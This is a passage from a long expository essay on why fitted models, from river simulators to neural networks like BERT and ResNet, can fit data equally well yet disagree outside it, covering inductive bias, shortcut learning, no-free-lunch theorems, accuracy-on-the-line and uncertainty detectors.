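Better measurements would not necessarily reduce the number of models that fit equally well. *A calibration framework for high-resolution hydrological models* (2020) points out that this equifinality occurs even with perfect data and a perfect model structure, because a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. Adding a neural network does not remove equifinality either. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) discusses a water and carbon cycle simulator whose physical parameters come from neural networks. Water returns to the air through plants, from the soil and from wet leaves, but the training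 data contain only the total, so different splits fit equally well. The split starts to matter when the forest is cut down, because the share that passed through the trees disappears.

Beven (2006) argues in *A Manifesto for the Equifinality Thesis* that modellers should take the possibility of multiple acceptable models more seriously. He warns that searching for a single optimum risks avoiding the question of which models are acceptable at all. His method, GLUE, keeps a collection of acceptable parameter sets, as history matching does, and makes a forecast with each. For the epidemic, the forecast peaks would range from 0.4% to 30%, showing that the early counts had not determined the peak. This range can still be too narrow, because it covers only the models that somebody thought to include.

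### Why held-out data miss the problem

A standard check for overfitting is to set some of the data aside, fit the model to the rest, and compare its scores on the two sets. A model that has fitted the noise does worse on the held-out data, because the noise there is different.

An underspecified model passes this check. If the modeller holds out every fifth day of the epidemic's first weeks, all three parameter pairs predict those days equally well. More data from the same weeks would fix overfitting but would barely help to distinguish the three pairs. That requires data from conditions where their predictions differ, such as the weeks around the peak. A held-out score measures how well a model predicts further cases of the same kind, so many models can have the same score and still disagree about other kinds of cases.

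### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Neural networks allow a direct test, because researchers can repeat the training and change only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes a well-known early experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by present standards. The researchers started 100 copies from the same pre-trained weights and fine-tuned (trained further) each one on pairs of sentences to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer varied between copies.

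On held-out pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs in which both sentences contain the same words but the first does not imply the second, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy averaged 19% and ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so most copies were applying the wrong rule that one sentence implies another if their words match.

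Not every result depended on the seed. None of the 100 copies scored above 4% when the first sentence was in the passive voice, and all 100 correctly labelled two thirds of the ordinary held-out pairs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that copies relying on word overlap and copies using grammar occupy separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. This suggests that the spread among copies reflected different solutions, not only noise around a single one.

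Choosing the copy with the best held-out score may not help either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on another sentence task. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the paper attributes only 0.21 points to real differences between the copies. Most of the rest came from the particular examples in the test set. The 15% of copies with the best scores on one held-out set beat the average by only 0.09 points on another. A held-out score does help to weed out bad runs of the larger version of BERT, where real differences between copies accounted for 2.08 points of a 2.24-point standard deviation.

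D'Amour and colleagues ran the same kind of test in several fields. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds and tested them on ordinary photographs, distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
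| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Pixelation increased the spread in accuracy across copies more than twentyfold, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would be most accurate on pixelated ones. But average accuracy fell by 56 points, far more than the difference between a typical pair of copies, so underspecification explains only a small part of this failure. Its effect is clearer in individual predictions. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet photographs.

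Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the usual test set. Two of them had nearly identical probability calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, although the new camera supplied only 287 images. D'Amour and colleagues also found the effect in linear models. They built 1,000 that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives of groups of genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The models performed about equally well on British participants, but their ranking on that group was almost unrelated to their ranking on participants from other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135).

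### Fitted models as measuring instruments

*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, January 2026) asks what underspecification means for scientists who treat a model's output as a measurement. Two thermometers are interchangeable only if they give the same reading in the same air. Žliobaitė's criterion for fitted models, measurement stability, similarly requires that all models a training procedure could legitimately produce give about the same value for the same observations.

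Her test uses public air-quality records and two linear models that infer temperature. Both models use absolute and relative humidity, and each also uses signals from two gas sensors that the other lacks. She fitted them to the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20%, and tested them on the rest. They performed similarly on standard tests. Their errors were comparable, their prediction intervals contained the true value about equally often, and they deteriorated at a similar rate when she added noise to the inputs. But the difference between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature, so a scientist who switched models partway through a study could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the weather.

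Žliobaitė presents these results as charts without stating the errors in degrees, so the practical importance of the disagreement is hard to judge. She also deliberately chose two different sets of sensors, which is a bigger change than a new random seed. The models may disagree because they are linear, while the relationship by which absolute and relative humidity together determine air temperature is curved. The weights on the gas sensors may partly compensate for the missing curvature, as the fitted slope of the simple machine compensated for friction, and weights on different sensors would do so differently.

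*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) examines a related practice in neuroscience, where researchers often take the vision network that best predicts people's judgements as the best account of how people see. Avitan and Golan tested this inference in simulations where they knew the right answer. They first fitted each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out, adjusting only a linear transformation of the network's final features. They then chose one fitted network, generated artificial judgements from it with as much randomness as people show, and refitted all 20 networks to those judgements from scratch. If the inference were sound, the network that generated the judgements would predict new ones best.

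With a few thousand artificial judgements, the right network came first in fewer than 20% of the simulations, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000, a typical size for a smaller experiment, it came first in fewer than half, and with 4.2 million it still came first in fewer than 80%. Overfitting does not explain the result, because the networks were scored on pictures that were not used in the fitting. The number of parameters does not explain it either, because giving every network the same number did not help. The flexibility of the transformation mattered more. Less flexible versions made the right network easier to identify but predicted human judgements worse.

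The exact percentages depend on the 20 networks and the one task. The simulations were easier than real research in one respect, because the right answer was always among the candidates, whereas real studies compare artificial networks with the human visual system, which none of them matches exactly.

### Inductive bias

When several models fit the data equally well, the inductive bias determines which one training returns. The choice affects the model's predictions outside the data, so the bias works like an assumption about those cases, even if nobody intended to make one.

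A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that a river rises 1 centimetre for every millimetre of rain, and that two rain gauges have recorded the same amount on every day of the fitting period. The model is

rise = w₁ × gauge 1 + w₂ × gauge 2

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. If a storm leaves 10 millimetres in the first gauge and none in the second, the model predicts 10 × w₁, but the records contain no information about w₁ alone.

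Gradient descent still returns a definite answer. The two gauges have identical readings, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at zero, they end at 0.5 each. The table shows this case and four variations. In three of the variations, the second gauge reports in half-millimetres, so its numbers are twice as large and a perfect fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Adam is a widely used optimiser that scales each weight's steps according to the size of that weight's recent gradients.

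| Training procedure | Units of gauge 2 | w₁ | w₂ | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | mm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 cm |
| Gradient descent from (1, −0.4) | mm | 1.2 | −0.2 | 12 cm |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | half-mm | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 cm |
| Adam from (0, 0) | half-mm | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.3 cm |
| Tiny penalty on the absolute size of the weights | half-mm | 0 | 0.5 | 0 cm |

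Four of the five models fit the records perfectly, and the one trained with a penalty fits them almost perfectly. The forecast for the storm depends on the starting weights (which a random seed would normally supply), the optimiser, the penalty and the units. Each row implies a claim about the river. The last implies that rain at the first gauge has no effect on it. A hydrologist would dispute that claim at once, but the code doesn't state it and contains only a penalty that many programmers add out of habit.

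The mix of data determines how much the other choices matter. In this noise-free example, a single day with rain at only one gauge would fix both weights, and all five procedures would agree. McCoy and colleagues suggest making networks more consistent by using training data that cover more kinds of sentence or models with a stronger inductive bias.

Training a large network involves many more such choices. D'Amour and colleagues list the method for setting starting values, the data representation, the number of examples per step and the learning rate, and add that the available hardware can influence several of these. Engineers usually make these choices to speed up or stabilize training. Together the choices act as a prior, and the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that it is the wrong one.

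### A network that continues in a straight line

Architecture contributes its own bias, and for a small network the bias follows by simple algebra. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. With one input x and one layer of units, the output is

f(x) = c + a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂) + …

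Each unit switches on or off at one point, x = −b/w, where the graph has a kink. To the right of the last kink, every unit with a positive w is on and contributes the straight line a(wx + b), and every unit with a negative w contributes zero. These lines add up to a straight line, so f is straight there, with slope equal to the sum of a·w over the units that are on.

Three units are enough to imitate the Highway Code's formula, d = v + v²/20, at speeds up to 30 mph:

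f(v) = 1.5·max(0, v) + max(0, v − 10) + max(0, v − 20)

| Speed (mph) | Formula (feet) | Network (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | 26.25 | 27.5 |
| 30 | 75 | 75 |
| 50 | 175 | 145 |
| 70 | 315 | 215 |

Up to 30 mph, the network's predicted stopping distance is never more than 1.25 feet off. Its last kink is at 20 mph. Above that speed, all three units are on and the network follows the line 3.5v − 30. At 70 mph, its prediction is 100 feet too short.

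The random seed can also change the prediction. Suppose the network has a fourth unit, a₄·max(0, v − 35). This term is zero at every speed up to 30 mph, so it affects neither the fit nor the gradient, and gradient descent leaves a₄ at its random starting value. The prediction at 70 mph is 285 feet if that value is 2 and 145 feet if it is −2.

Deeper ReLU networks also have finitely many straight pieces, so they too eventually become linear, but this fact alone doesn't determine how soon. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that in practice the networks become linear almost immediately outside the data. They trained networks on curves such as quadratics and cosines, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions moving outward from the data. They also proved that for very wide networks with two layers, the slope approaches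 a constant, and the difference between them shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance.

The networks therefore failed to extrapolate most curves. But they extrapolated linear relations correctly, provided the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When some inputs had only positive values in training, the errors were much larger. Xu and colleagues compare this to a collection of photographs that shows camels only in deserts and so lacks some combinations of features. Other kinds of unit have different biases. For example, units that square their input extrapolate a quadratic well in a two-layer network but not in a four-layer one, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

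In the stopping-distance network, this bias is the legible assumption that distance grows beyond the data at the same rate as at the edge of the data, which a driver's handbook is enough to refute. The same mathematics is much less informative for photographs. Moving straight outward from the origin multiplies every pixel value by the same number, which only makes the picture brighter, and most unfamiliar photographs differ from the training data in other ways.

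*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) examines how networks respond to inputs that differ from their training data, including rotated digits, noisy images, sketches and reviews by unfamiliar writers. Across eight data sets, the predictions moved closer to a constant as the inputs differed more from the training data. The constant was roughly the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a network trained on scans of which 70% were healthy, that would be a 70% probability of "healthy", whatever the scan showed.

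The proposed explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to patterns that occur in the training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed numbers added at each layer dominate the output. On their own, those numbers produce something close to the best constant answer.

Kang and colleagues also used this tendency in classifiers trained to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A network that always chose the same label, with probability p of being right, would earn 5p − 4 on average, so always declining is better unless one label makes up more than 80% of the data. A network that reverts to its best constant answer on unfamiliar inputs will then decline to label them. The choice of rewards lets an engineer choose and state a bias that would otherwise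 be unplanned. The researchers found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (ones altered to fool the network), and do not claim to know exactly when the tendency holds.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, such as "matching words imply a matching meaning." Networks learn shortcuts partly because using them can improve the usual score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous.

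Suppose a held-out test set from the same clinics as the training data contains pictures of 100 cancerous and 100 harmless lesions, and doctors have marked 95 of the cancers in ink and none of the harmless lesions. A network that detects only ink would classify 195 of the 200 correctly (97.5%), while one that relies on the skin itself might classify 180 correctly (90%). Anyone choosing by test score would pick the ink detector, but it would miss every cancer if another clinic used it before doctors had marked any lesions.

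D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure because the training data themselves favour the wrong rule, so retraining with another seed would not be expected to help. They distinguish it from cases in which a network can score just as well without the shortcut, and arbitrary features of the training procedure can determine how far it relies on the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured the correlation between each copy's gender-occupation associations and American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies and had little relation to their accuracy. They credit Geirhos and colleagues (2020) with the observation that the optimiser, for instance, can make some rules easier to learn than others.

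The distinction affects whether removing a shortcut lowers the test score. Removing the ink lowers the score on the original test set, because the ink carried information about the diagnosis. Removing a shortcut that does not improve the score may leave it unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions changed when they shifted the recorded time of day, which reflects hospital routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys, and two copies that differed only in their seed changed by very different amounts. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day predicted just as well on ordinary held-out records. The researchers could remove that input because they already suspected it, although the held-out score had not revealed a problem.

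## The argument that hidden assumptions make failures hard to foresee

A general argument implies that researchers will seldom suspect a hidden assumption in advance, as they did with the time of day in the kidney-injury network, and that people will usually learn what an automatically calibrated model assumes only after it has failed. The argument has four premises:

1. Any prediction outside the conditions of the fitting data rests on an assumption that those data do not test.
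2. Automatic calibration selects models for how well they fit inside those conditions.
3. To foresee a failure in a particular new situation, somebody must know which assumption the situation breaks.
4. Nobody knows the assumptions of an automatically calibrated model.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a false assumption can survive calibration, because the data don't contradict it. Premises 3 and 4 imply that nobody can spot it in time, so failures under new conditions are hard to foresee.

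The argument is much stronger for predicting which cases a model will get wrong than for predicting how many. A hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, may want to know how many scans its network will misread, or which ones.

### Why data cannot test an extrapolation

Suppose someone hangs weights of 1, 2 and 3 newtons on a spring, and it stretches by 1, 2 and 3 centimetres. The line "stretch = x" fits perfectly. So does

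stretch = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any value of c, because the added term is zero at all three weights. With c = 0.01, the curve stays within 0.004 centimetres of the line between 1 and 3 newtons, but at 10 newtons it gives about 15 centimetres instead of 10. With c = −0.01, it gives about 5. More measurements would rule out these particular curves, but a term with more factors would pass through the new points too. Engineers trust the straight line up to the load at which the metal deforms permanently. They know about that limit from other work on metals, and the three measurements contain no trace of it.

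David Hume raised the general difficulty, known as the problem of induction, in the eighteenth century. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, present his argument as a fork. Logic alone can't show that a past pattern will continue, since it could stop without contradiction. Experience can't show it either, because any argument from past patterns to future ones already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

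In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which are mathematical counterparts of the first half of the fork. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty (T) or not (N) each morning. Three mornings have eight possible histories. The table shows how many wrong predictions are made by two rules that both start by predicting T.

| History | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
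|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. This is true of all 128 possible rules, so on average every rule does as well as tossing a coin. The same counting applies to unseen inputs. If bowls differ only in temperature, colour and smell, with two values each, there are eight kinds. Someone who has tried six kinds faces four possible combinations of answers for the other two. For any pair of predictions, both are right in one combination, both are wrong in one, and only one is right in the remaining two.

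It doesn't follow that all learning methods are equally good in practice. The average gives every history the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Rao and colleagues, who describe this as a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that anyone who thinks the real world favours their algorithm has to justify that belief. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the equal weights and has not done so.

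Wolpert's later essay, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), compares two scientists who choose among the same algorithms. One picks the algorithm that did best on held-out data, and the other picks the one that did worst. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct a case in which the second scientist wins, although the theorem implies that there are as many such cases, weighted by performance, as cases in which the first wins.

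A weaker result, which needs no weights, is that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that for any algorithm that sees only a limited sample, there is a yes-or-no problem that some rule solves perfectly, but for which the algorithm has at least a one-in-ten chance of producing a rule that is wrong at least 10% of the time. This is enough to support premise 1, because an algorithm that succeeds must have a bias that suits the situation, and data alone can't guarantee that its bias does.

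Hume reasoned that because every inductive inference needs some assumption, all of them need the same one. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that this doesn't follow, just as everybody has a mother but not the same mother. Hume's single assumption, that nature is uniform, is too vague to check, but an engineer can look up a local assumption such as "This spring is still below its elastic limit." Evidence for a local assumption rests on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim that this regress ends. They do think the local account is much closer to how researchers actually justify their inferences.

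They apply the same idea to algorithms. Many standard methods need a model from the user as well as data, and it can be proved that such a method does about as well as the chosen model allows. A Bayesian method, for example, needs the user to state a prior. This defence is less helpful for a large neural network, because its architecture can represent so many functions that specifying it rules out very little. The inductive bias of the training procedure determines which of the remaining functions the network learns.

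### Whether broad training removes the problem

One objection to premise 1 is that its logic holds but may not matter much. If developers train a model on a large enough share of everything people have written and photographed, few situations may be new to it, and it may have learned general ways of handling those that are.

The best recent evidence for this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports two scores for the model on games that are not fully public. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, software that lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.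 TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is 62.7% against 7.8%, both on the Standard harness.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it was not just trying everything. It recorded the rules of each game in its own compact notation. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a small set of programs for one maze game, including one that compared its predictions with what happened next. A model that works like this collects observations in the new situation and tests its assumptions there, instead of only extrapolating from its training data. It also writes down some of those assumptions where a person can read them.

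This works when trying things out carries little risk. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a simple problem that exploration can't solve. One of two actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and the agent can't find out which is which until it has made an irreversible choice.

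Plaut also doubts that training can cover everything. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't establish whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training data, but they can't add every object, and new situations keep arising after training ends.

Broad training has not removed every shortcut either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models for errors caused by misleading associations, and the best model scored 37.9%. Those models date from mid-2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

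The ARC-AGI-3 scores also show how hard it is to forecast success. The same model gained 37 points when the software around it kept more of its earlier reasoning. On the Standard harness, its scores rose steadily from the low reasoning setting to the maximum, but it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 17.5% at the low setting. A user who knew only that the model had broad training could not have predicted either result.

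### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

A more direct objection is that nobody needs to know a model's assumptions if statistics can predict how often it will fail. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy under new conditions against its accuracy under familiar ones, on a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%. In many cases the models fell almost exactly on a straight line.

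| Familiar conditions | New conditions | R² | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | A new set collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same kind of pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pre-trained on other pictures | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
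| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Accuracy usually fell under the new conditions, but by a predictable amount. On the small photographs, changing a model's size, length of training or amount of data changed its accuracy but kept it on the line. This weakens the argument considerably, because premise 2 looks harmless if selecting for fit inside the data also selects for accuracy outside them, and premise 3 looks false if a failure rate can be predicted from a graph. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found something similar for language models, whose loss on unfamiliar computer code followed their ordinary loss more closely than it followed several measures of their internal geometry.

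There are important exceptions, one of which Miller and colleagues found in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test how well models detect tumours at a hospital absent from training. Among models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined the same images more closely. They took ten pre-trained networks and retrained only the final layer of each, varying the random seed and stopping after one to ten passes through the data. They also trained thousands of final layers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. For most of the ten networks, beyond a certain point, higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one. Earlier work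 could easily miss this, because the downward trend disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the layers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other data sets.

This happens because a shortcut, like the surgical ink, can raise accuracy in one place and lower it in another, for instance if the new conditions reverse the association behind it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the usual relationship. It also proves when a linear classifier must have a large error under new conditions. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports an extreme case in which small networks had to use a true-or-false flag to decide which numbers counted. The version with the lowest error in familiar conditions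 (1.8 on average) had the highest error outside them (11,916). Part of that increase may reflect larger numbers in the outside test, but other versions had learned to use the size of a number in place of the flag.

So the straight line also rests on an assumption, roughly that the new conditions do not reverse any association the models rely on. People can sometimes check this without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer. When accuracy follows a line, agreement follows the same line, and when accuracy does not follow a line, as with the tissue images, agreement doesn't either. But *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy from unlabelled data, using 1,444 models and 29 data sets. Most worked well on artificial distortions such as blur but generally failed on natural changes, such as a new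 style of image or a new camera location.

All of these methods also need data from the new conditions. A hospital can run unlabelled images from its new scanner through a network before relying on the results, but no such data exist for a kind of flood or financial crisis that hasn't happened yet.

Accuracy under one set of new conditions is also a poor guide to accuracy under another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models on sentence pairs like those in the BERT experiment and tested them on seven other collections. One group of models averaged 96.1% on familiar pairs, 86.0% on one new collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After removing the part of each score that accuracy on familiar pairs could predict, they found no stable pattern in how the remaining scores were related. Scores on two collections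 could rise and fall together for one model but move in opposite directions for another. The experiment covers a single task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so larger systems may behave more regularly.

Even a perfect forecast of a network's accuracy gives only its error rate. A doctor who knows that the network will misread one scan in ten still doesn't know which scans to check.

### Probabilities and warning signals

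Perhaps the model can supply that information. If it assigns low confidence to the scans it is likely to misread, or if a detector flags unusual inputs, a doctor can check those scans without knowing which assumption they break.

Jessica Hullman, in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, explains that someone who decides purely on the basis of a well-calibrated prediction can't do better than treat its probabilities as the true ones. But engineers usually calibrate a model by adjusting its probabilities on held-out data, so this holds for cases like those in the data. A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A 70% chance based on thousands of similar patients looks the same as a 70% chance for a patient unlike any in the records.

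A model could report how far its own probabilities might be wrong. Hullman cites work by Bengs and colleagues showing that no loss function reliably rewards a model for reporting this second layer of uncertainty faithfully, because there is no true answer to compare it with. A reader of her post replied that some settings have a substitute for the true answer. For example, when several people label the same case independently, their disagreement shows how uncertain the case is.

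Averages can also hide larger errors on individual targets. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines a program that uses the early steps of an AI agent's work to predict whether the agent will succeed. After a correction for how common success was, the overall gaps between predicted and actual frequencies were 0.017 for success and 0.042 for failure, but the gaps for individual targets were as large as 0.14.

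Plaut's research agenda offers the most developed version of this objection. He accepts that new situations will keep arising and proposes that an agent should detect them and ask for help. He and several colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can do nearly as well as its human mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are beyond repair. The proof assumes that what the agent has learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. It also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

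Experiments in the video game CoinRun show why the measure of similarity matters. An agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and succeeded about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his colleagues then let the agent hand control to a mentor. Two established kinds of detector did no better than asking for help at random. A simple rule of asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability did better, but no method had more than moderate success. Plaut suggests that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than detectors usually have to find.

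Language models give better signals of likely error in some respects. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions. Models fine-tuned for chat gave poorly calibrated probabilities, but they were still more likely to be right when they assigned a higher probability to their chosen answer. This link was stronger in more capable models. Each question had a single correct answer, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks with many steps.

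A detector that looks only at a model's inputs will miss some changes, such as ice on the road when the model is the stopping-distance formula. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) gives an example from models that rank company shares. Averaging the model's uncertainty over many predictions did not reveal a change in the market. The paper attributes this to small, correlated samples and to a shift in the relation between inputs and returns, caused by a variable the model did not receive. The same method worked well on distorted photographs, where the distortion is part of the input. Across 95 batches of 10,000 pictures, average uncertainty closely followed the actual error (rank correlation 0.926).

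Detectors weaken premise 3, since a user can learn that a particular prediction is risky without knowing why. But each detector depends on a choice about which differences count, and no choice seems best everywhere. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) found that the ranking of detection methods changed from one data set to another.

### People's hidden assumptions

The last objection, which concerns premise 4, is that everyone relies on expert judgement even though people don't know all of their own assumptions either. In the essay *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit compares human reasoning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Part of AlphaGo searches through sequences of moves, which anybody can follow. The other part is a neural network, trained on a huge number of games, that rates how promising a position is but can't explain its ratings. Kulveit argues that mastery of a field often consists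 of something like that network.

Asking experts to explain their decisions can make those decisions worse. Kulveit thinks people often reach a conclusion by intuition and then produce an argument that played little part in reaching it. If a critic refutes the argument, the expert may abandon a sound judgement, or keep it and find another argument. A Go grandmaster who played only the moves that were easiest to justify would play worse.

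This objection is a good reason not to demand a full list of assumptions before using any model, but it doesn't refute the argument. If intuition works as Kulveit describes, the argument applies to experts as well as to automatically calibrated models, and an experienced doctor's judgement may fail just as unexpectedly on an unfamiliar disease.

Kulveit recommends describing the source of a judgement when its workings can't be explained. In his example, someone doubts that a colleague would benefit from a certain system for organising work. The person says that this feeling comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and that similar feelings have proved right more than half the time, rather than inventing reasons. The listener can then ask whether the colleague resembles those people. A developer can likewise document a network's training data and past performance, although performance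 under one set of conditions is weak evidence of performance under another.

Premise 4 is too strong. People know some assumptions of nearly every fitted model, such as the inputs it leaves out, the period its data cover, or the straight line a small ReLU network follows beyond its last kink. But they don't have a complete list, and they can't tell from a good score whether the missing assumptions matter.

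### What remains of the argument

After these objections, the argument survives in a narrower form:

1. Any prediction outside the fitting conditions rests on a local assumption that the fitting data do not test. Broad training makes such predictions rarer, and a system that can explore safely may be able to test the assumption on the spot.
2. Selecting for fit inside those conditions often improves accuracy outside them, but it can also reduce it, and the fitting data alone do not reveal which will happen.
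3. People can often estimate a failure rate, or flag a risky input, without knowing the assumptions. Before any data from the new conditions exist, however, they usually need to know the relevant assumption to foresee which cases will fail and in what way.
4. For most automatically calibrated models, people know some of the assumptions but not all of them.

The conclusion is that particular failures are hard to foresee when they depend on an assumption nobody has identified and there is no data yet from the new conditions. This claim is about what people currently know, so it weakens with each assumption that someone identifies and checks.

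## How fitted models performed under conditions they had not seen

Hydrologists have decades of rainfall and flow records for hundreds of rivers, and some of those decades were much drier than others. Researchers have used these real changes in conditions to test both readable equations and neural networks. Weather forecasting allows a second comparison, between models built from physical equations and neural networks trained on past weather. These tests give some evidence on whether writing down a model's assumptions makes its failures smaller, or at least easier to foresee.

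### Fitting on wet years and testing on dry ones

In 1986 the hydrologist Vít Klemeš recommended the differential split-sample test for models meant for use in a different climate. An ordinary split-sample test scores a model on held-out years. In the differential version, the modeller chooses fitting and test years with contrasting climates. Someone who expects a drier future fits the model on wet years and tests it on dry ones.

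A simplified example shows how a model fitted in wet years can fail in dry ones. Suppose a catchment, the area of land that drains into a river, loses 200 millimetres of rain a year plus 60% of the year's rainfall, mostly to evaporation. In wet years with 1,000 millimetres of rain, 200 reach the river. A modeller who assumes that a fixed share of the rain becomes flow will fit a share of 20%. In dry years with 850 millimetres, or 15% less rain, the model predicts 170 but only 140 reach the river, so it overestimates the flow by 21%. A model fitted on the dry years would underestimate the flow in wet ones.

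Real river models are less crude, since they track how wet the soil is, but many err in the same direction. *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions* (Coron, Andréassian and colleagues, 2012) tested three models on 216 catchments in southeast Australia, most with records from 1974 to 2006. An algorithm fitted each model to a ten-year period, and the researchers then ran the fitted model on every ten-year period that did not overlap with the first. Repeating this for all starting years gave up to 156 tests per catchment. The researchers checked which climate differences went with large errors only after running the tests, so they did not have to guess in advance whether rainfall or temperature would matter.

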